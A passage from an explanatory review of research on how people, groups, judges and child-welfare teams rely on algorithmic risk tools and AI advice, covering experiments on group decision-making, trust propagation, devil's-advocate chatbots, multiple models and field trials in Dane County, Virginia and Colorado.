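The recidivism and puzzle experiments may conflict partly because they measured reliance differently. Chiang and colleagues mainly used the agreement fraction, while Natali and colleagues counted only the cases where people gave up a right first answer. But the recidivism groups also accepted more wrong predictions than individuals did, so measurement is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

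A third result, from an older experiment on automation, is that having a second crew member made no detectable difference to how often people missed events or followed wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes simulated flights by 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid announced events and told the pilot how to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could err and that their instruments were always accurate. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

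| | Reoffending | Logic puzzles | Simulated flights | Trip planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of group | 2 or 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Could members check the advice? | Barely | Yes | Yes, with instruments | Yes, if information was exact |
| Private answers before advice? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What people knew of the model's record | 5 of 8 right | First 9 right | Told it was good but imperfect | No record beforehand |
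| Groups compared with individuals | More reliance | Less automation bias | No difference | Not tested |

#### Whether members can demonstrate the answer

In a logic puzzle, a member who finds the answer can prove it to the others, which gives the group a reason to reject a wrong answer from the AI. Nobody can prove during a discussion how a particular defendant will behave, so a group that disagrees cannot settle the matter this way and may turn to the model. This difference between demonstrable and judgemental tasks fits both main results.

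The idea that groups benefit from checkable answers does not fit the simulated flights so well, because either crew member could have proved the aid wrong by looking at an instrument. Probably nobody looked. Only the pilot could respond to events, and the second person had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch. Skitka also cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because they made less effort. A group therefore benefits from a checkable answer only if somebody checks it and tells the others.

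The trip-planning results complicate the explanation further. When exact information made the best route easier to demonstrate, pairs followed the AI mostly when it was right, but when the information was uncertain, they followed it less often. Groups may find it easier to reject bad advice when they can demonstrate the best answer, yet not always defer to a model when they can't.

#### Whether members answer alone first

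When people answer privately before seeing the model's answer, the group has several opinions that the model has not influenced. With four people working on a puzzle, for example, the AI's answer is then one opinion among five. If they see its answer first, they may all start from the same suggestion, as in the opening calculation. This could explain why the puzzle teams resisted bad advice and the recidivism groups did not. It would also fit the trip-planning pairs' reluctance to follow the AI.

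However, the students who solved puzzles alone had also answered first, so this step can explain why teams did better only if it helps groups more than individuals. That is plausible, since a team of four can compare the advice with up to four independent opinions instead of one. But none of these experiments tested it by comparing groups that answered privately first with groups that did not.

#### The model's early record

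The recidivism groups appear to have relied on COMPAS more than the puzzle teams relied on their AI, even though COMPAS got three of the eight practice cases wrong and the puzzle AI's first nine answers were right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a good start encouraged groups to rely on a model. However, the tasks differ in so many other ways that the results don't rule out some effect of early errors.

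Individuals and groups within each experiment also saw the same sequence of right and wrong advice. The model's early record can therefore explain why groups reacted differently from individuals only if groups interpret that record differently, perhaps because one member remembers an error and reminds the rest. The participant who brought up COMPAS's practice mistakes did this, but the chat logs do not show how often such reminders changed a decision.

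The most plausible explanation is therefore the combination of answers that can be shown to be correct and members who first answer privately, though the evidence comes mainly from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A panel that assesses reoffending cannot prove its predictions, but it can ask members to write down their own before they see the model's score, or assign one member to argue against the score.

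## How dissent, second opinions and several models change a group's reliance

Members of a group can influence one another's reliance on a model even before they discuss a case. A caseworker who has hardly used a model may distrust it because a colleague complained about it. During the discussion, somebody may argue against the model's prediction, or a second model may contradict it. These influences can change the level of reliance (how often the group follows the model) or improve discrimination (how well the group tells right predictions from wrong ones). A change in level alone improves decisions only if the group had been following the model too often or too rarely.

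### How trust passes between people

In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee judged that trust depends on reputation and gossip, but the model of trust it presented covers only two parties. *TIP*, by Yaohui Guo, X. Jessie Yang and Cong Shi, includes colleagues as well. The name stands for "trust inference and propagation". The model keeps Guo and Yang's formula, trust = α ÷ (α + β), and their rule that a person's own successes with the tool add to α and failures add to β. It adds a second rule for when a colleague reports how much they trust the tool:

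- If the colleague trusts it more, α rises by a weight for good reports × trust in the colleague × the difference between the two levels of trust.
- If the colleague trusts it less, β rises by a weight for bad reports × trust in the colleague × the same difference.

Suppose a caseworker has an α of 6 and a β of 4, so her trust in a tool is 0.60. Her trust in her colleague is 0.80, and both weights for reports are 5. If the colleague reports a trust of 0.90, α rises by 5 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.2, and her trust rises to 0.64. If he reports 0.30 instead, β rises by 1.2 and her trust falls to 0.54. The lower report changes her trust more, even with equal weights, because her trust started above 0.50.

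The rule does not account for how many cases the colleague has seen, and it counts the same opinion again each time he repeats it. If he keeps reporting 0.90 and she never uses the tool herself, her trust will eventually approach 0.90, only more slowly if she trusts him little. A careful observer would count an unchanged opinion once, but opinions repeated around an office may well influence people the way the rule describes.

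Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and rated it. The partners then exchanged ratings, and each rated the drone that the other had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored the partner's reports. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the full model has two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and the researchers measured its error on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The pairs shared a bonus, which gave them a reason to report honestly.

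Distrust of an AI teammate may spread more easily than trust. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. In a later laboratory experiment with 40 people, the same research group found this pattern both within and between teams. Within a team, people developed trust or distrust by working with the AI, while between teams they were more vulnerable to distrust spread by word of mouth.

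In *TIP*, a report counts for more if it comes from someone the listener trusts, and *You, Me, and the AI* proposes the same for workplaces. But *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that while people who learned the right answer after each decision trusted the more informative advisers, people without this feedback tended to trust advisers who shared their biases. Judges rarely get such feedback, so they may listen most to colleagues who make the same mistakes.

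Sometimes people know only that others use a tool. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023) reports an experiment in which people's willingness to use an algorithm depended on whether they learned that others' adoption of it was weak or strong. Adoption is poorer evidence than a colleague's report, since colleagues may use a tool only because their court requires it.

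Reports and visible adoption affect trust in the tool as a whole, but people can't learn from them whether it is right about the defendant under discussion. They can therefore change how much people rely on the tool, but do little to help them tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

### Second opinions from peers

A colleague's opinion of the case itself could help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, provided that the colleague disagrees with the model more often when the model is wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with 428 online participants, who each worked alone to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answers of a model that classified 15 of the reviews correctly, and some also saw a peer's answer to each review. The peers had judged the reviews earlier, without seeing the model's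 answers, and Lu and colleagues had sorted the peers by how often they agreed with the model. The other figures in the table are derived from the published agreement rates.

| | High-agreement peers | Medium-agreement peers | Low-agreement peers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with the model | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Are right | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| Disagree when the model is right | 18% | 49% | 69% |
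| Disagree when the model is wrong | 40% | 53% | 73% |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 57% | 73% | 74% |

Participants who saw second opinions followed the model less, especially if the peers often disagreed with it. When the peers usually agreed with the model, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. But the model gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so across 20 reviews the second opinions prevented about 0.6 errors and caused about 0.9. Accuracy did not change significantly with any set of peers. If the same shifts occurred with a less accurate model, second opinions would prevent more errors than they caused if the model was right less than about 66 per cent of the time. COMPAS is close to that threshold, with an accuracy of about 65 per cent.

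Participants gave disagreement too much weight. The last row of the table shows that the model was still more likely to be right than a peer who disagreed with it. Yet Lu and colleagues' estimates imply that when a high-agreement peer disagreed, a typical participant's chance of following the model fell from 87 to 67 per cent if the model was right, and from 79 to 55 per cent if it was wrong. Disagreement from low-agreement peers had about as much effect, although it was almost no help in judging whether the model was right. A peer's agreement did not make people follow the model more.

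In another experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinions either to a peer or to another AI model. The label made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 336 people, showed a second opinion only to participants who asked for it. Fewer than two in five of those who could ask ever did. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 people who had asked for a high-agreement peer's opinion at least once with matched participants who could not ask. Those who asked followed 47 per cent of the model's wrong answers, compared with 61 per cent for the matched participants, and did not reject significantly more right ones. They seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because they asked slightly more often when the model was wrong. But the difference in accuracy (73 against 69 per cent) was not statistically significant, and people who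 choose to ask may differ from others in ways that the matching missed. With low-agreement peers, underreliance rose even among those who had asked.

### A devil's advocate

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. People in this role often argue without conviction and may worry about being disliked for it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

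Chiang and colleagues formed 120 groups of two or three people to predict reoffending in Broward County. For each of eight defendants, members first made a private prediction, then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp unreliable for some defendants by training it without the records of Black defendants who had fewer than ten previous adult offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5 per cent of such defendants, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. The practice cases included no such defendants, so the groups could not discover the weakness beforehand.

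Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all based on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's language models. The versions differed in two ways:

- **Target:** the chatbot objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the one that most members had made at first.
- **Interaction:** it either posted three short objections at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version checked whether each message contained an argument for the position it was supposed to attack, and if so, replied with a challenge.

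Only the interactive version that objected to RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or at most about 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control on three measures, and at least one of those twelve comparisons could easily reach that level by chance. Accuracy improved mainly for defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data. Groups did not become significantly better at rejecting RiskComp's wrong predictions, even for the defendants it handled badly. The chatbot had RiskComp's predictions but no information about which records were missing from the training data, so it had little basis for a more specific warning.

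Objecting to the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The version that posted three objections to RiskComp at the start may have made groups follow its correct predictions more often (p = 0.062). Perhaps groups became more confident in a prediction after finding the objections easy to answer.

An advocate that always objects to the model does so whether the model is right or wrong, so the objection itself gives the group no information. If the group gets better at telling the model's correct advice from its incorrect advice, the improvement has to come from how members respond. Groups with an interactive advocate that objected to RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Across the experiment, interactive advocates sometimes corrected misreadings of the file, such as treating a 21-year-old as a juvenile. They also repeated themselves and asked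 about facts that weren't in the file, and some groups began to ignore them.

The groups that argued with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but they also had the lowest opinion of their own work. Their members rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. A parole board that judged the procedure by how members felt about it might therefore abandon it even though it was helping.

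### An equal place for the AI

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, gave an AI the same right to speak and vote as the people in the group. Twenty English teachers in China worked in ten pairs, and each pair formed a committee with an AI called AESER to rank three student essays. All three members ranked the essays separately, presented their reasons, questioned one another for up to 15 minutes and then voted. AESER's scores and explanations came from a real model, but a researcher secretly controlled when it spoke. It asked about disagreements when the teachers fell silent for about five seconds. It offered to change its ranking only if it was uncertain and the teachers held a different view.

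The teachers valued AESER's contribution and thought it could make decisions fairer and more objective, but it remained a secondary member because it could not build on others' arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. Zheng and colleagues did not compare these committees with ones where the AI only advised, so the study cannot show whether an equal vote improves decisions.

If an AI is as accurate as each person and errs independently, the majority vote of two people and the AI is right 72 per cent of the time, the same as for the three independent people in the earlier example. But if each person also copies the AI in a random half of cases, the figure falls to 67 per cent, because the AI influences the result through their votes as well as its own. Giving an AI a vote therefore makes most sense if the others vote before they see its answer. Giving the AI a vote also settles in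 advance how to resolve a disagreement between two people, since its vote decides. Some pairs in the earlier COMPAS experiment may have resolved their disagreements this way.

### Several models at once

A group could also consult more models instead of adding people to question one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan, who worked alone. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five models, and then gave a final answer. The models were decision trees, each right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, and a language model put the reasons for each prediction into words.

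People made more accurate decisions with three models than with one on the income task (about 74 against 71 per cent correct) and the dating task (68 against 64 per cent), but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task. The number of models had little effect on how often people switched to the majority's answer. Giving the models human names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

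What mattered more was whether the models agreed. The table shows the results for reoffending with five models.

| | All five agree | One disagrees | Two disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant switches to the majority's answer | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Switches when the majority is right (RAIR) | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Keeps a right answer when the majority is wrong (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
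| Final answer right after initial disagreement with the majority | 67% | 37% | 45% |

A single dissenting model greatly reduced conformity in the reoffending task, and also in the dating task (from 65 to 42 per cent), but the reduction for income was not statistically significant. When people had initially disagreed with the majority, the dissenting model made them less accurate for reoffending and did not significantly change their accuracy in the other two tasks. Participants seem to have used one model's dissent as a reason to keep their own answer, whether or not that answer was right.

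The comparison does not isolate the effect of dissent, because Tsuchiya and Baba let it arise naturally. Models tend to disagree about difficult cases, in which their majority is also more likely to be wrong. It is therefore sensible to follow a unanimous panel more often than a divided one. Doing so helps people judge when to rely on the panel, but it does not help them spot the cases in which a unanimous panel is wrong.

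#### Why agreement between models can be weak evidence

Agreement between models, like agreement between people, is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of five models is right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent,

chance that a unanimous answer is right = 0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.99

Now suppose that in a random half of cases all five go by the same clue and give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that they err independently in the rest. Then

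chance that a unanimous answer is right = (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 0.74

A court that saw five such tools agree might feel almost certain, although the agreement was hardly better evidence than one tool's prediction.

Recidivism models are likely to share errors because they learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol. Every model that Farič and Bratko trained on the Broward data had the same racial pattern of errors. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees whose predictions varied, but all the trees came from a single random forest, a method that trains many trees on random samples of the same data, in this case 500 cases. A court that wants an independent second opinion would do better to choose a tool with different data or methods, and to check how often both tools are wrong about the same people.

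### Teams with two AI teammates

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because models that err independently will rarely give the same wrong one. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such questions in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, every team chose two of 16 AI systems as teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

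The players' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59 per cent of the time. The final answers were right 82 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 78 per cent from always picking the better of the two AI answers. Teams switched 82 per cent of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, compared with 68 per cent on average. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45 per cent of the time, even if one of them was right.

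Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer in more than 10 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent overall. Gor and colleagues attribute the first result to confirmation bias, but they selected cases in which the shared answer turned out to be wrong, which makes the teams' judgement look worse than it was. A team that sensibly trusted an answer it and an AI had reached separately would also fail in those cases.

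Teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using the AIs. Strong teams tended to rely on the AIs too little and weak teams too much, while teams of middling skill had the best balance. This pattern is uncertain because there were only nine teams, but it would make sense if strong players remembered how often they were right in general and did not notice when a question was outside their knowledge.

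In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without the players' approval unless the team muted them. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the right answer was "Christ", and its team muted it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But muting is a blunt way to control reliance because it blocks an AI's right answers along with its wrong ones. Teams could still use a muted AI's suggestions on the questions they answered together.

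The tournament also showed the clearest improvement in telling right advice from wrong. When the AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds. Teams that relied on the AIs' stated confidence to revise an answer were right only 52 per cent of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and made players 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players could check those clues against the question and see how each AI had performed in earlier rounds. A panel that assesses reoffending can check a tool's reasons against the file, but it seldom learns which of two conflicting predictions was right.

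## What happens in courts and child protection agencies

Judges and caseworkers often have information about a case that is not in the model's inputs, have aims besides accurate prediction, and are held accountable for their mistakes. Any of these differences could make them treat a model's output differently from how participants in experiments do. Field studies show how often these officials depart from a model's recommendations, and sometimes whether the model improves their decisions, but seldom why they depart from it.

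### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County experiment was the first randomised trial of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a working court. One judge took part and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the full trial.

When the judge did not see the PSA, the decision matched its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about three quarters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but this judge agreed with it that often without seeing it. On balance, seeing the PSA changed about one decision in eighteen, or nearly a fifth of those where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' lay participants switched to their model's answer in a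 similar share of disagreements, 23 per cent.

The extra agreement did not detectably change the quality of the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Neither error became significantly more or less common when the judge saw the PSA, either overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people separately.

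The second kind of error is invisible in any single case, because nobody knows what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The trial can still show whether such errors became more common. Since chance decided which cases came with the PSA, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Call that share s. Some of these people did get a signature bond, and the court can see that they stayed out of trouble. The rest got cash bail needlessly, so

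needless cash bail = s − signature bonds with no new crime

Suppose that 55 in every 100 cases end in a trouble-free signature bond without the PSA, and 53 in every 100 with it. If s in every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, then needless cash bail is imposed in s − 55 cases per 100 without the PSA and s − 53 with it. Although s is unknown, it cancels out when we compare the two groups, so the PSA must have caused two more needless cash bails per 100 cases.

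The calculation works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw the PSA, since that knowledge might change their behaviour. It also assumes that showing the PSA in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another.

For the PSA alone, the researchers could calculate only the range of error rates described earlier, which still showed more needless cash bail than under the judge. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, it was also harsher than the judge.

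Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of case where seeing the PSA would help the judge. The only ones they found had fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new crimes, and a flag for violence. Showing the PSA only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. This judge's light reliance on the PSA was therefore close to appropriate, whatever the judge thought of it. Another judge might have more to gain from seeing it.

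### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied courts across Virginia over many years. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts statewide used a points-based tool to choose them. If someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scores below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the file recommends an alternative punishment. The judge can look up the score inside, but the file doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

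Judges followed 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion, though prosecutors share the responsibility because most felony cases end in a plea bargain. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation mattered by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had almost the same score but were not recommended for diversion. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

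This jump shows that the recommendation influenced sentences, but it doesn't show that judges believed the prediction. Virginia judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, and a low score brings diversion within the guidelines, so the recommendation makes leniency easier to justify on paper. Judges can also ignore the recommendation and sentence within the ordinary range without giving a reason.

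The tool did not achieve its purpose. Sentences became about 7 per cent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores, but about 10 per cent longer for the fifth with the highest, so the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving jail time towards riskier people should have reduced it. In their main analysis, the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point.

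A second tool allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores, but after its introduction the average sentence for rape fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges suggested to Stevenson and Doleac that this happened because a judge who wants to be lenient can defend the decision by pointing to a low score if the person reoffends. If this is right, fear of blame can make judges use a score whether or not they trust it.

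#### Who received departures

Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 *Online Appendix* to the published study shows which defendants received shorter or longer sentences than others with the same risk score. The figures below also control for the sentence recommended by the guidelines, the judge, and a more detailed risk score that the researchers built. The percentages are converted from the published estimates.

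| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
| --- | --- |
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The largest difference is for young defendants, defined in the 2019 version as those under 23. The tool adds 13 points for anyone under 30, more than the 9 it adds for five or more previous incarcerations as an adult. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and less to blame for what they do. A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old may still accept that 20-year-olds reoffend more often.

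If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. In simulations in the published version of the 2019 paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), strict adherence reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young defendants.

Mercy cannot explain the longer sentences for black defendants. Recorded differences in risk probably can't either, because the researchers' own score accounts for them and includes race as a predictor. The judges may have been biased, or they may have responded to something about the cases that the database doesn't record. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentencing. But among the half of judges who relied on the tool most, measured by how strongly they responded to its cutoff, sentences for black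 defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants.

#### A fading influence

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants whom judges diverted also declined, from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent by 2017. The researchers suggest that the effects of novelty and training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and did not find it useful.

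In a statewide survey of judges by John Monahan and colleagues, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38 per cent said they relied primarily on their experience as judges. One judge likened using the tool to going to psychics.

Low trust in this tool would have been fairly well calibrated. Its AUC was 0.579, well below those of COMPAS and the PSA. The researchers' more complex model, which had more information, reached only 0.591. Both scores are low partly because everyone the tool scores has committed a similar, nonviolent offence, which leaves few easy comparisons. Judges rarely learn who reoffends, so it is less clear that they lost interest because they had noticed the tool's errors.

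### Overrides by bail judges

Some judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of 62 bail judges, whose cases were assigned at random. A minority made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues then collected information from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived out of state. Adding this information to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for the successful judges but worsened them for the others. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address,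 which is a weak predictor of how they will behave before trial. Both groups had more information than the algorithm, but the successful judges seem to have paid attention to the relevant parts. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 62 judges.

Jon Kleinberg's team found a similar problem in bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They were most likely to release a high-risk person if the current charge was minor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this shows that judges give too much weight to whatever is most conspicuous in a case. A judge who overrode a tool because of a conspicuous detail would feel well informed but would usually make the decision worse.

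In Kentucky, the effect of risk scores on bail depended partly on where judges used them. Stevenson and Doleac cite Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), along with earlier work by Stevenson, as showing that racial disparities grew after courts adopted pretrial risk assessment, largely because judges in some regions used the scores more than judges in others. Such a gap can grow even if no judge treats black and white defendants differently. For example, if judges in a mostly white county start to follow recommendations for release while judges in a county with many black defendants ignore them, more white defendants are released before trial and the statewide gap widens.

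### What the pooled studies show

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies is more favourable to risk tools than the Dane County and Virginia results. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that the tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If the incarceration rate had been 50 per cent, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean a fall to 39 per cent. If the reoffending rate had been 40 per cent, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean a fall to 36 per cent.

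The first of these reductions is large, but the tools may not have caused it. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence overall as weak. Many studies of this kind compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, and a court that adopts one to reduce its jail population may change other practices at the same time. Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but few of the studies were of high quality. The randomised trial in Dane County provides stronger evidence about cause and effect, though it covers only one judge.

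### Child protection teams

Child protection workers often have information that their tools lack, because someone has just called to report a specific concern. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a child welfare tool that showed some wrong scores because of a fault. The staff who screened calls followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. General distrust of the tool would have made them disregard right and wrong scores alike, so they must have had other evidence about the families that helped them tell which scores to doubt.

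*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested whether such a tool protects children. The trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, choosing about 30 per cent. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. It bases the score mainly on the family's history with the agency and does not use the new allegation. Its AUC is 0.76.

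Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether a score was available for each household. The trial covered 4,681 children, and children who were reported again stayed in the same group. Where a score was available, the team read the allegation aloud, usually looked up the score, and then talked until everyone agreed. According to meeting notes, teams consulted the tool in at least 73 per cent of these cases.

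The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could influence less easily than they could influence its own records of abuse.

| Outcome after the first report | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury, per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
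| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

An index that combined six such measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six moved in the right direction, but the effect sizes are uncertain. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them or the comparison of the worst 1 per cent. When a team tried to see a score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children fared about as well as those in the control group, which supports the study's conclusion.

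#### Better decisions without following the score

The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often than before. In the control group, a child's score had almost no relation to the chance of an investigation, and making the score visible hardly changed this. But investigations increased for children who later came to harm and decreased for children in better health, although by the usual measures of reliance the teams would seem to have ignored the tool.

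There were good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. State law requires the agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history with the agency, and it does not allow an investigation if the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, however high the score. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have achieved little.

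Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation by running a computer analysis of the language in the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. The notes changed when a score was available, and teams seem to have paid more attention to what it did not cover, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that a ready summary of the family's history freed the team to think about the new allegation.

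In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, groups sometimes used the COMPAS prediction to settle a disagreement. The Colorado teams had to decide whether a visit would help, but the score predicted foster care, so they could not treat it as the answer. The agency had also trained them with examples of why they shouldn't decide by the score alone. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history.

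The tool did more to reduce differences between groups of children when larger teams used it. Grimon and Mills connect this with Chiang and colleagues' finding that people deciding in groups had a smaller racial gap in accuracy than people deciding alone. But the trial did not randomly assign team size, and nobody made these decisions alone, so it cannot show that discussion caused the benefit.

The evidence on race is encouraging but limited. Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores when the tool was not used, but the rates were comparable when it was. The whole trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

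The results may not hold at every agency. In a similar trial elsewhere, Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted the trial and left it too small to detect effects on children.

### What an override says about trust

An official may override a tool because they distrust it, have information it lacks, or are pursuing a different aim. A single override looks the same in the records whatever the reason, but each reason should leave a different pattern across many cases.

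Overrides based on useful information should turn out well more often than chance would predict. The successful bail judges' overrides did, and the screeners in De-Arteaga's study were more likely to override the score when it was wrong. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the Public Safety Assessment helped the judge override it correctly.

If judges override a risk tool because they have a different aim, their overrides should vary with features of the case that matter to that aim, even among defendants with the same risk. The leniency towards young defendants in Virginia fits this pattern well. Stevenson and Doleac conclude more generally that studies probably exaggerate how badly judges predict when they treat every departure from predicted risk as a mistake. Such studies would also exaggerate how much judges distrust risk tools.

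Distrust is harder to identify. A distrustful official should respond less to the tool in all kinds of cases, and even less after bad experiences with it. The tool's fading influence in Virginia could reflect distrust, but it could also reflect judges forgetting their training. The records show decisions but not attitudes, and an anonymous survey cannot show whether the judges who scorned the tool were the ones who overrode it.

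Judges may also avoid relying on a tool because they worry that doing so could damage their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of pretrial risk scores. Its premise is that a score can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use it. A judge with this concern might think a score is right but still not want to be seen relying on it.

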